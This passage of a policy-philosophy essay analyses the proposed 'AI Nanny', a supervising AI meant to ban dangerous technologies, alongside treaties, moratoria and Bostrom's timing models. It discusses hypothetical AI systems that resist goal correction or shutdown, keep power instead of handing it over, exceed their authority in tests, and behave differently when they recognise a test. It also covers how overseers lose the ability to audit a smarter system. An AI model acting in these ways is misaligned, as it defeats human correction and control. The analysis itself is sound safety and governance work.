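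The instruction to be open-minded looked like a security hole to jimrandomh. A persuasive chemist might convince the Nanny that it had misunderstood the ban on molecular factories and that his own factory was allowed. The Nanny could reliably tell good advice from bad only if it already understood its goals correctly, but it needs advice because it may not understand them. He thought the arrangement might work if the Nanny took suggestions only from a few exceptionally good thinkers, provided they stayed sane and kept their values into extreme old age. If they died or retired, anyone who influenced the choice of their replacements could influence the Nanny.

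The instruction also covers only mistakes of interpretation. If the makers had written down the wrong goal, the Nanny could understand it perfectly and resist any attempt to change it, because of the inhibition against modifying its goals. Researchers now call an AI's willingness to accept correction corrigibility. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to give an AI a shutdown button that it would neither resist nor try to get someone to press. None of the methods they examined met all their requirements.

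### Omohundro's argument about power

Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would still tend to seek some of the same things, because having more resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal. An AI that chose irrationally would also be open to exploitation. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay a little for each exchange, a trader could take its money indefinitely. A capable AI would therefore have reason to make itself more consistent, and to gather resources and improve itself to achieve more.

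Goertzel admired Omohundro's paper but considered its arguments mainly evolutionary. He thought they applied to an AI that must compete for survival with others of about equal strength, which the Nanny would not have to do. This answers the argument about the trader, who would have to be capable of exploiting the machine, but not Omohundro's other arguments. As Sotala and Yampolskiy present it, the case rests on ordinary economics, and extra resources would help a machine abolish disease even if it had no competitors.

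The Nanny would have enormous power from the start, so the more important question is whether it would give that power up. Goertzel has a partial defence, because the handover is one of the AI's goals. An AI with the goal of handing over control in year 200 has reason to survive until then and no reason to refuse when the time comes. But it also has to abolish disease and scarcity and block dangerous technologies. If it calculated that its successor would do these things worse, keeping power would serve most of its goals and violate one. Its choice would depend on how much weight its makers had given to the handover, and they could not see the result until year 200.

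Omohundro also expected AIs to protect their goals from change. This supports Goertzel's claim that the Nanny's goals would be stable, but the Nanny would protect a badly written goal just as firmly.

### A limit on intelligence and a job that strains it

Goertzel's phrase "mildly superhuman" suggests a machine that its makers could test and more or less understand, but he also compares the people it supervises to a room full of chimps, who could not audit their keeper. If the gap in intelligence were that large, people could not check the Nanny's reasoning or tell whether it had described a plan fairly. With a smaller gap, they could check more of its work, but a hidden team with good software would have a better chance of outwitting it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a rough consensus that outside restraints might buy time with less advanced AIs but are useless against truly superintelligent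 ones.

They also describe a possible compromise by Stuart Armstrong, in which people check an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, that AI checks a slightly more intelligent one, and so on up the chain. But errors could accumulate. If the chain had ten links and each judged the next correctly 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain would be right only about 90 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors.

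The limit is loosely worded, since it discourages only rapid changes to the Nanny's intelligence. If intelligence could be measured on a simple scale, an improvement of 2 per cent a year would hardly be rapid, but over 200 years it would multiply the starting level by about 52. The limit also does not clearly prevent the Nanny from building a separate, more intelligent machine to help it.

Suppose the Nanny found signs of a hidden AI that it could not match. Its mandate to block threatening technologies would give it a good reason to improve itself quickly, despite its inhibition against doing so. Goertzel does not say which should prevail. The Nanny could lose control to the hidden AI if it obeyed the inhibition, but if it followed the mandate, the limit would fail just when it had the strongest reason to improve itself. So jimrandomh's suggestion seems better. He liked the idea of temporarily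 limiting an AI's intelligence while people developed and tested it, but not of giving the limited AI full control over the world.

### A police force without general intelligence

Alexey Turchin, whose work with Denkenberger and Green compared global solutions to AI risk, tried to avoid the problem by removing the general intelligence. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), he proposes a worldwide "AI police" made of narrow AI, programs limited to tasks such as recognising faces or finding patterns in databases. Its power would come from huge amounts of data and state backing. Turchin thinks a nuclear superpower's intelligence service would be most likely to build it. The agency would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over other countries, which might last no more than a year. It would then install surveillance everywhere and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly. He says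 he is describing the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent rather than recommending it.

A collection of face-recognition and data-analysis programs probably wouldn't develop its own goals, so this design reduces the danger of a disobedient machine. The people in charge would become the greater danger. Turchin expects that whoever seized such power would more likely have nationalistic or sectarian aims than an interest in AI safety, and he warns that corrupt officials could use the system for private profit. He also worries that the system would have a blind spot when watching its own operators.

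Turchin acknowledges in *Narrow AI Nanny* that a world government without more advanced AI might fail to foresee new dangers, and that one that developed it would face the control problem again. His plan relied on narrow AI advancing while AGI lagged behind. But by 2026 general-purpose systems could write software and do parts of AI research, so a police force limited to narrow tools would probably have less capable AI than the people it was watching.

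### An emulated human in charge

Turchin's other variant, in *First human upload as AI Nanny*, keeps general intelligence but gets it by emulating a human. The emulation would already have human values and would understand instructions in context. Its makers could choose somebody with years of training in moral philosophy and AI safety. Turchin also expects an emulation to be hard to improve. He estimates that running it 1,000 times faster would multiply its performance only by roughly the logarithm of 1,000, which is about three or seven, depending on whether he means the base-10 or natural logarithm.

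Turchin thinks overseers could read the emulation's thoughts because they would take the form of an inner dialogue, which is optimistic, since people do much of their thinking without words. He acknowledges other difficulties. People abuse power, suffer from mental illness, rebel and usually do not want to be switched off when a job is finished. An emulation might feel like a prisoner or a slave, and with good reason. Turchin replies that we know the typical ways in which humans fail, could test the emulation extensively and could use narrow AI to correct its behaviour. He responds similarly to Goertzel's doubt about turning a copied brain into a nanny, saying that we know more about the human brain than about any AGI, since no AGI exists yet.

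None of this experience covers a 200-year term. At 1,000 times normal speed, the emulation would experience 200,000 years, and nobody knows what that would do to a human mind. Its overseers could restore an early copy from time to time, but the restored copy would lack what the emulation had since learned about the projects it was watching. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that if people copied emulations freely, the most useful and compliant copies would multiply, so the values of the whole group could change even if no individual's did. They think a fast emulated team could gain time to solve other AI problems, but its members would need to be extremely trustworthy because they could have tremendous power.

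The plan also requires whole brain emulation, one of the technologies that the ban would cover. Somebody would have to develop it before the supervisor existed to restrict it, and others could then copy or steal the scanning methods and software. Because brain scanning is far behind, Turchin suggests building a simplified model of the mind from working parts instead. He concedes that if the model were too simple and effective, it would be the kind of universal AI he wants to prevent.

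### What tests could show before the launch

Developers who followed Goertzel's advice to test the machine first could start with much narrower instructions than his seven goals. Suppose they gave it 100 tasks with clear limits and it exceeded its authority in eight.

If the tasks were a random sample of one kind of work, the true rate would probably be between 4 and 15 per cent. But testers often choose situations that are likely to cause trouble, so the figure would be a poor guide to ordinary use. Counts like these also don't show why a system exceeded a limit. It may have misunderstood the limit, pursued its task too single-mindedly or ignored the limit, and each problem would need a different fix.

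Such a result would be a strong reason not to install that machine, since keeping to the limits of a single task is far simpler than guarding the world. It would be weaker evidence about a later design with different training or explicit goals, which might behave better.

A perfect test record would not prove that the Nanny would keep to its mandate. If testers saw no violation in n independent runs, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the true violation rate was below about 3/n. To show that the rate was below one in a million, they would need about three million runs without a violation. If the Nanny made a million important decisions a year, even that rate would mean about one violation a year. The Nanny might also recognise a test and behave differently, and no test could fully reproduce the conditions of controlling the world.

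Violations would also be harder to identify in a Nanny than in a test system, which has plainly gone too far if it breaks into an outside computer without permission. A Nanny would have permission to break into computers whenever it judged that somebody's project threatened its goals, so an inspector would have to decide whether that judgement was reasonable.

If tests revealed a fault, the developers could hold the machine back, because it would not yet be in charge of anything. They would lose that option once they installed it, but every extra month of testing would give somebody else more time to finish an unsupervised AI.

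## Who may impose such a ban, and when it should end

Even a supervising AI that obeyed its orders and could stop every project it found would need some right to rule eight billion people. Force is usually justified on the grounds that it prevents harm to others. That may justify stopping people from making plagues or molecular weapons. It is a weaker reason to forbid adults to alter their own brains, and it does not settle who may impose the ban or how long it may last.

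### Harm to others and the comparison with government

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. Anyone who builds an uncontrolled superintelligence puts everyone else at risk, so Mill's principle would allow others to stop them even if they meant well. Governments already act against risks before anyone is harmed, for example by forbidding people to keep plutonium at home.

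Goertzel compares the Nanny to government. He calls himself a rebel who hates bosses, but he is not an anarchist, because he suspects that without governments, armed gangs would impose something worse. He says that Stone Age people could do without government because they were few and had few dangerous technologies, and that later technologies made government both necessary and possible. He expects technology to do the same for the Nanny. He quotes Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others.

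Churchill was defending a system in which people can dismiss their rulers, but they could not dismiss a Nanny. A Nanny would also lack the limits that exist even on a dictatorship, where some subjects can emigrate, soldiers can refuse to fire, and other states can oppose the regime. Goertzel's comparison therefore supports having some worldwide authority over dangerous technology, but it is a much weaker argument for giving that authority to a machine that nobody can remove.

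A critic commenting on Goertzel's essay wrote that "dreams of superhuman patriarchs legitimate the existing structures of oppression". The critic seems to mean that people who believe humanity needs a wise and powerful guardian will more readily accept the powerful people they already have. Human Iterations' *Transhumanism Implies Anarchism* (2017) offers a related left-wing alternative. It says that most of the planet's computing power is in the minds of people trapped in slums and shantytowns, and that freeing and connecting those minds doesn't have to wait for AI.

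This criticism is partly fair. Comparing people to chimps does make their judgement look worthless, and the builders of a Nanny would probably come from rich companies or powerful states. But the danger Goertzel wants to prevent would remain, because a freer and better educated world would have more people able to build a dangerous machine, as well as more people able to solve the world's problems.

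### People who never agreed

Most people would never have consented to the Nanny, and those born during its term would have had no chance to. Even if 99 per cent of the world's population agreed to it, 80 million people would not have.

The best reply is that people have not consented to the alternative either. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everybody to the risk without asking. A standard of unanimous consent would rule out both the Nanny and the projects it is meant to stop.

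This reply works well for a narrow ban. Stopping a company from endangering its neighbours leaves the neighbours' own situation roughly unchanged. But Goertzel's Nanny would also be in charge of abolishing disease and scarcity, and would have access to everybody's buildings and vehicles. The need to stop a dangerous project does not justify such broad powers. A supervisor that only blocked a short, published list of projects would need less consent than one that managed the world.

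### What a majority may do to a minority

Instead of requiring consent, Goertzel gives the Nanny an inhibition against actions that a strong majority of people would oppose. If a strong majority meant two-thirds, the Nanny could still do something that 60 per cent of people, or 4.8 billion, opposed. A small minority would have no protection. The Nanny could also influence what people approve of, which would weaken this safeguard further.

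Majorities have often wronged minorities in the name of health. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws passed by elected legislatures, and the Supreme Court upheld one of those laws in 1927.

Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, imagines a subtler case. New treatments can restore function to many disabled people, and a health official wants to save money by curing them. Many would welcome the cure, but others have spent years building a life and an identity around the body they have, and would experience a compulsory cure as an attack on their dignity. A Nanny with a mandate to abolish disease would have a similar reason to press treatment on people who did not want it, and most of the public might see no problem with that.

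The supervisor's makers could deal with this as constitutions do, by listing rights that no majority can override. One could be the right of a competent adult to refuse treatment, which would protect the disabled people Sandberg discusses without weakening the ban. A right to enhancement is harder to include, because the ban is meant to deny it to the minority who want it. The best reply to them is that a minority can also wrong a majority. If a few thousand people could make themselves intelligent enough to take control of the world, everyone else would have a strong interest in stopping them.

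### One's own body and brain

Sandberg calls the right to modify oneself, or to refuse modification, morphological freedom. He argues that people have a right to live and to seek happiness, and that they can do neither without freedom to act. That freedom means little if somebody else controls their bodies, so they also have a right to their bodies. In his view, the rights to freedom and to one's body together imply a right to change that body. He extends the argument to the brain, because "our freedom of thought implies a freedom of brain activity."

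The right to modify one's own body is a negative right, so others may not stop a person who wants green skin, though they don't have to help. Sandberg says that no social circumstances make it acceptable to overrule this right, which seems to rule out the ban on brain enhancement altogether.

Morphological freedom applies to only part of the ban. Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults and sets aside "pre-persons". Parents who edit an embryo are changing someone else, so they would need a different argument, such as reproductive freedom. The right applies most directly to adults who want brain implants, and perhaps to those who want to become emulations.

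His practical argument is that a government's bad decision affects everybody under it, whereas the damage from an individual's bad decision about their own body mostly stays with that person. He points out that governments and large organisations, rather than individuals, have committed the worst abuses of biomedicine. This is a strong reason against letting a supervisor restrict ordinary implants and drugs. But the argument fails for the kind of enhancement that most worries Goertzel, because a person who became far more intelligent than everybody else could make mistakes that affected the whole world.

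A later essay by Sandberg, *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, leaves more room for restriction. It treats the freedom as limited by a person's other moral duties, which surely include a duty not to endanger everyone else. It also considers what the right is based on. If that is autonomy, for example, the right does not cover changes that would destroy a person's autonomy.

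The New Atlantis criticises the idea as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme, and Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, warns that an absolute version could endanger future generations. Neither criticism shows that a worldwide ban is justified, because a government can refuse to recognise an unlimited right and still need a good reason for each restriction.

The hardest part of the ban to justify is restricting people for what they might become able to do. States restrict dangerous possessions whatever the owner intends, but they do not stop a talented student from learning chemistry, even though some chemists have made poison gas. Sandberg notes that learning a skill also changes the brain. A supervisor could therefore defend a limit set far above what education achieves, but not a general ban on people becoming cleverer.

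### Cognitive liberty and the UNESCO recommendation

Advocates of cognitive liberty make a similar claim about the mind alone. One of them, Wrye Sententia, wrote a chapter on the subject for *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). The legal scholar Nita Farahany, in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), takes cognitive liberty to include mental privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination over one's own brain.

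Mental privacy and freedom of thought would limit how a supervisor enforces its ban. International human rights law treats freedom of thought as absolute: governments may restrict how people act on their beliefs, but not the beliefs themselves. Goertzel's 2004 Singularity Steward might scan brains for thoughts about molecular assemblers, which would violate this freedom. The right to alter one's own brain has much less legal support, as drug laws in most countries show.

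In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, the first global standard for the field. Its principle of freedom of thought is meant to ensure that individuals keep control over their mind and body (UN News, 2025). According to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*, the Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy, ensure fair access to therapeutic devices and prevent misuse in commerce and at work. It also covers consent, the protection of children and use outside clinics, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics of neurotechnology*.

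Someone who wanted an implant to become more intelligent could appeal to the words about control over mind and body. But the access CADE describes is to therapy, so the recommendation supports protection from unwanted intrusion more clearly than a right to radical enhancement. The recommendation is also not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. It matters here mainly because nearly every government has now endorsed mental privacy, which would be hard for a supervisor with sensors everywhere to respect.

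### Who dies while the world waits

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, roughly 12 billion would die in 200 years. If a good superintelligence could have saved many of them, the delay is one of the largest harms of the ban.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom assessed the harm of delay by counting everyone who might ever live. By that count, each second of delay in settling the nearby universe prevents trillions of potential lives. Extinction would prevent all of them, so safety matters far more than speed. He calculated that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a 200-year ban would be justified if it lowered the risk by only about one in five million.

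Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that launching it kills everybody, an immediate launch increases average life expectancy compared with never launching if

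(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Let p be the risk if they launched it today and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Let m₀ be the present death rate, 1/40 a year, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. In Bostrom's simplest model, the best time to wait is

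t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if the expression in square brackets is below 1. The table gives the results in years for several values.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| 95% | 31 | 21 | 15 | 10 |

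Waiting helps little if safety work is very slow, and people need not wait long if it is fast. Even with a starting risk of 95 per cent, the formula never gives a wait longer than about 32 years, whatever the rate of progress. It gives a 200-year wait only if the risk starts above about 97 per cent and hardly falls.

Bostrom's model supports Goertzel's reply that the Nanny would keep people alive in the meantime. If deaths from ageing were about to fall by 90 per cent, Bostrom says, waiting 50 years would carry no more risk of dying than waiting less than 10 years does now. If the death rate before launch fell to m₁, the formula would give no reason to launch as long as risk remained. In Bostrom's fuller models, an eventual launch is still the better choice, because life afterwards could be much better and people prefer to have good things sooner.

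Delay would also harm some people more than others, since an 80-year-old with heart disease cannot wait several decades for a safer machine as a healthy 20-year-old can. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should shorten the delay. He rejects the argument for waiting that people who reach 70 have already had a full life. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

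A supervisor could compensate these groups by giving them its best available medicine first. That would help the poor more than the dying, who will not live to receive any later benefit. But the ill and the poor would die with everyone else if an early launch went wrong, and many of them might prefer a delay to protect their children and grandchildren.

Average life expectancy also leaves out much of what people care about. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people want the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. The formula also gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a policy that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years, though few would accept the second. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for faster AI development abhorrent in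 present circumstances.

In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors. The two papers answer different questions, so they don't contradict each other. A supporter of a 200-year ban has to give considerable weight to people who do not yet exist, or show that the Nanny would keep living people alive in the meantime.

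### Tyranny that nobody could outlast

The reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" suggests that a temporary delay would do little harm, but a permanent one would be a catastrophe. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked what could make a totalitarian government last. Twentieth-century totalitarian regimes had trouble with succession, and the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao relaxed control. These regimes also had freer and richer neighbours, which made their failures visible and kept them under military pressure.

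Caplan thought new technology could remove both weaknesses. Longer lives could keep a dictator in office, better surveillance could find dissidents, and genetic screening could select for obedience. A world government would have no neighbours. He guessed there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. His reasons apply especially strongly to a Nanny, which would not grow old, would have no rival, and would have robots that never refused an order.

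The machine's makers might also become tyrants. When asked whether the makers would secretly program it to obey only them, Goertzel replied that others would probably suspect this and torture them for the password. This is a poor safeguard, because torture could pass control to someone crueller. He also suggested that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger. That is a much better answer, though outsiders would need to be able to inspect the finished machine as well as the plans.

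The best defence of the Nanny on this point is that tyranny could also arise without one, since a company or government that reached superintelligence first might use it to rule everybody. But the many states and companies that exist now make such a takeover harder, and a successful Nanny would remove that protection as soon as it took charge.

### Why no single party should decide

Goertzel thinks one party might conceivably install the Nanny without asking anyone else. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described a problem with acting alone, even with good intentions, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides whether it happens, and that party is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

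Suppose ten governments could each install a Nanny that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one installs it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that a party in this position share its information and give weight to the others' judgement, for example by holding a vote. If nine others have examined the same plan and declined, their refusal is evidence that something is wrong with it.

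The same argument supports restraining AI companies, because the most optimistic company would otherwise decide for everyone when to build superintelligence. So a government that cites the unilateralist's curse to stop a company can't consistently install a Nanny on its own.

Giving every government a veto would create the opposite problem. If the plan were good and each of the ten had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one would veto it would again be 65 per cent. If six of the ten had to agree, the chance of either mistake would be below 0.2 per cent. Real governments would do worse, because they read the same reports and tend to make the same errors.

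### A date or a condition

The Nanny's mandate is to hand over control within 200 years. Taken literally, this allows an earlier handover, although Goertzel treats the period as fixed when he answers critics. The successor must be more intelligent than the Nanny, but Goertzel does not list safety as a requirement. If the deadline arrived before anyone knew how to build a safe successor, the Nanny would have to hand control to an unsafe one or break its mandate.

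A condition would avoid this. The ban could end when researchers had shown that a successor would be safe, whether that took 20 years or 300. Goertzel similarly suggests that people might relaunch the Nanny with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. Conditions also do better than dates in Bostrom's models, because a policy based on test results allows an early launch if the results are good and a delay if they are bad.

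But somebody has to decide whether the successor has met the condition. In Bostrom's model, a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If nobody improved the system between tests, one with an 80 per cent risk would almost never pass five in a row, one with a 20 per cent risk would do so about 33 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent risk about 59 per cent of the time. The tests would therefore expose a very dangerous system, but five passes would not show whether the remaining risk was 10 or 20 per cent. If the Nanny judged the results, it would be ruling on its own replacement, and if people did, they would be assessing a mind more intelligent than the Nanny, which is already more intelligent than they are.

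Making the end of the ban depend on a condition also gives those in charge an excuse never to end it. In the discussion that Althaus started, Richard Kennaway called temporary emergency measures a standard trap in politics. His example was the British income tax, which Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. It expires every year, and Parliament renews it.

Temporary powers do sometimes end. Parliament abolished an earlier income tax in 1816, against the government's wishes, after the wars with France ended. In 2001 the US Congress set an end date of 2005 for some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. It later made most of them permanent and kept extending the rest until they lapsed in 2020. In both cases elected legislators could let the power end, but people under a Nanny would have no such control unless its makers gave it to them.

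Bostrom describes how a delay could go on forever without anybody intending it. The people in charge of a launch could keep putting it off, like a swimmer who resolves to enter cold water but hesitates each time the moment comes. If they were always fairly young and healthy, each generation would also have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition usually ends such delays, but a worldwide supervisor would have no competitors.

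Combining an end date with a condition would work better than using either alone. The ban could lapse after, say, 20 years unless a large majority of countries voted to extend it, and end sooner if a successor passed agreed tests. Those who wanted to continue the ban would then have to win the vote. The Nanny would also have to obey the result, so its makers would have to give up the idea that it alone controls when it steps down.

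### The forbidden research that the successor needs

A complete ban could never end, because it would forbid building the more intelligent AI that is meant to replace the Nanny. Carl Shulman's narrower reading of the rule, which allows authorised work, removes this contradiction, but the work in approved laboratories would still be dangerous.

Approved researchers could learn a lot from weak prototypes, but eventually they would have to test one that the Nanny might be unable to contain. They would also be the only people who understood the AI that would rule the world next. To limit their power, the Nanny could let rival teams check the work, but each additional team would make a leak more likely.

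Bostrom's work on timing raises a further problem for a long ban. He expects safety research to advance moderately while people have only earlier systems to study, very quickly for some weeks or months once they can study superintelligence itself, fairly quickly for about another year, and more slowly after that. If he is right, researchers could learn less from decades of theory under a strict ban than from one year with a working but confined superintelligence. He would therefore move quickly towards superintelligence and pause briefly before using it widely.

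This is a serious objection to stopping all advanced AI research for two centuries, but a weaker one to a supervisor that let one closely guarded project proceed. Bostrom's plan, however, assumes people can study a superintelligence without losing control of it, and Goertzel wanted the extra time because he doubted they could.

### Ending the ban without a sudden leap

Knowledge and hardware could keep improving during the ban. Bostrom warns that if a pause covered AI but not the rest of computing, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended, in a world that had never adapted to weaker systems.

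Suppose that chips doubled in performance every two and a half years and that better algorithms halved the computing a project needed every two years. After 20 years, chips would be 256 times as fast and algorithms 1,024 times as efficient, a combined gain of about 262,000 times. A project that once needed 100,000 chips would need less than half of one chip. The ban might fail before its end date, because anyone with a home computer could break it.

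The supervisor could freeze chip development and ban research into better algorithms, but that would extend the ban to much of computer science. Or it could lift the ban in stages, allowing ten times as much computing power at each stage and then waiting several years to see what happened. Closing a 262,000-fold gap would take about six stages, or 18 years at three years each. If the ban had a fixed end date, the supervisor would have to start lifting it long before then.

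Bans on the other technologies would need to end differently. Limits on embryo editing could be lifted with fairly little disruption, because edited children would take years to grow up. With molecular nanotechnology, engineers might spend the whole ban designing factories on computers, and many groups could be ready to build on the day it ended. The supervisor would have to put defences in place first and then gradually let groups build factories, perhaps starting with a few locked ones. Emulation would be the hardest to phase in, because emulations are easy to copy.

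## Treaties, moratoria and defences as alternatives

Goertzel agrees that an AI Nanny is an odious idea, but he asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less odious. Governments could sign a treaty, scientists could refuse to do certain work, engineers could build defences, or AI companies could slow down by themselves. None of these would put an AI in charge of the world, but each would cover only part of what the Nanny would.

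### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed treaty text is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a halt that would last until people can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus.

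The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that it takes:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only methods on an approved list;
- below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The upper limit, for training new models, is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that took about three times as much compute as the limit allows.

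To enforce these limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one, so using a small hidden cluster would be a slow way to cheat.

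A two-year training run would stay that slow only if algorithms stopped improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the same run would take a week in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and more efficient chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Inspectors would interview researchers, follow their careers and work inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers, which makes such monitoring more feasible than it sounds.

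Informants would receive asylum. A country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, up to 20 times a year. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that never signed, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

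These rules are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Either could veto a surprise inspection of itself, because inspections of this kind need the Executive Council's consensus. Each would still have its spies and the right to use force, but using force would mean attacking a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country could permanently switch off the other's chips. That would make cheating much riskier, but each government would be giving its rival the power to cripple its AI industry.

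A government could also misuse the monitoring against its own citizens. The treaty's proponents reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if someone can control a superintelligence, and the proponents doubt anyone will manage to in time. Their better answer is that several governments would share authority over the monitoring and its scope would be narrow.

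They concede that the political will does not exist. They cite the international ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for stopping a technology early, but the convention behind that ban is now a less encouraging example. In November 2026, its 128 members agreed to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, although nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The convention's decisions need every member's agreement. A coalition run by two countries would avoid the need for unanimity, but everybody else would have little say in it.

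### What would carry over to other technologies

The draft would already restrict whole brain emulation to some extent. Sandberg and Bostrom's lower estimate for running a human brain, 10¹⁸ operations a second, is more than 60 times what an unregistered cluster could perform. The draft would also allow restrictions on connectome research if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

Molecular nanotechnology has no equivalent of the FLOP, so a treaty would need to limit what devices can do, for example by banning molecular robotic arms that can help build more such arms. The rules about people would transfer more easily, because very few groups can place atoms precisely and inspectors could get to know most of their members.

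The draft is least suited to genetic enhancement. Twenty inspections a year would cover few of the fertility clinics in a country that has hundreds, and nobody would bomb a clinic to stop an embryo transfer. But the protected channel for informants might have stopped He Jiankui, since some of the scientists who knew about his project had no obvious body to report it to.

### When scientists hold back

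In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers around the world complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that matched the risk. They still ruled out the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. According to ORF Middle East, their guidelines shaped the rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels now used in laboratories worldwide.

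Asilomar worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and the full pause lasted only months. The authorities relaxed the rules when the dangers turned out to be smaller than feared. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause research briefly, but not that they would give up something profitable for decades.

Heritable gene editing has been a harder test. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. He Jiankui started such pregnancies anyway. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and two pioneers of CRISPR, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself following public notice and debate.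 In May 2025, three organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Many countries ban such pregnancies, but no worldwide treaty does. The proposed moratorium would allow laboratory research on embryos that are not implanted, so the methods would keep improving while it lasted.

The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes nanotechnology, began work on voluntary guidelines for the field at a workshop in 1999. Under the Foresight Guidelines, developers should not build replicators that could copy themselves in nature. A designer could, for example, make them depend on an artificial fuel. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but it would not stop somebody who wants a weapon. Nobody can yet build a replicator of this kind, so the guidelines have not been tested in practice.

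### Mirror-image bacteria

The closest parallel to an early ban on nanotechnology concerns mirror bacteria. Many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had once hoped to build mirror life, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They thought it was at least a decade away. BBC Science Focus gives 10 to 30 years and reports that no group is known to be working on it, although the EU, the United States and China had funded projects as recently as 2019.

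The warning about mirror life has had some effect. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a moratorium, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for such work, according to ECOticias. In 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued their own warning. British government advisers have stressed the uncertainty, since a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting cells, according to KZ24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

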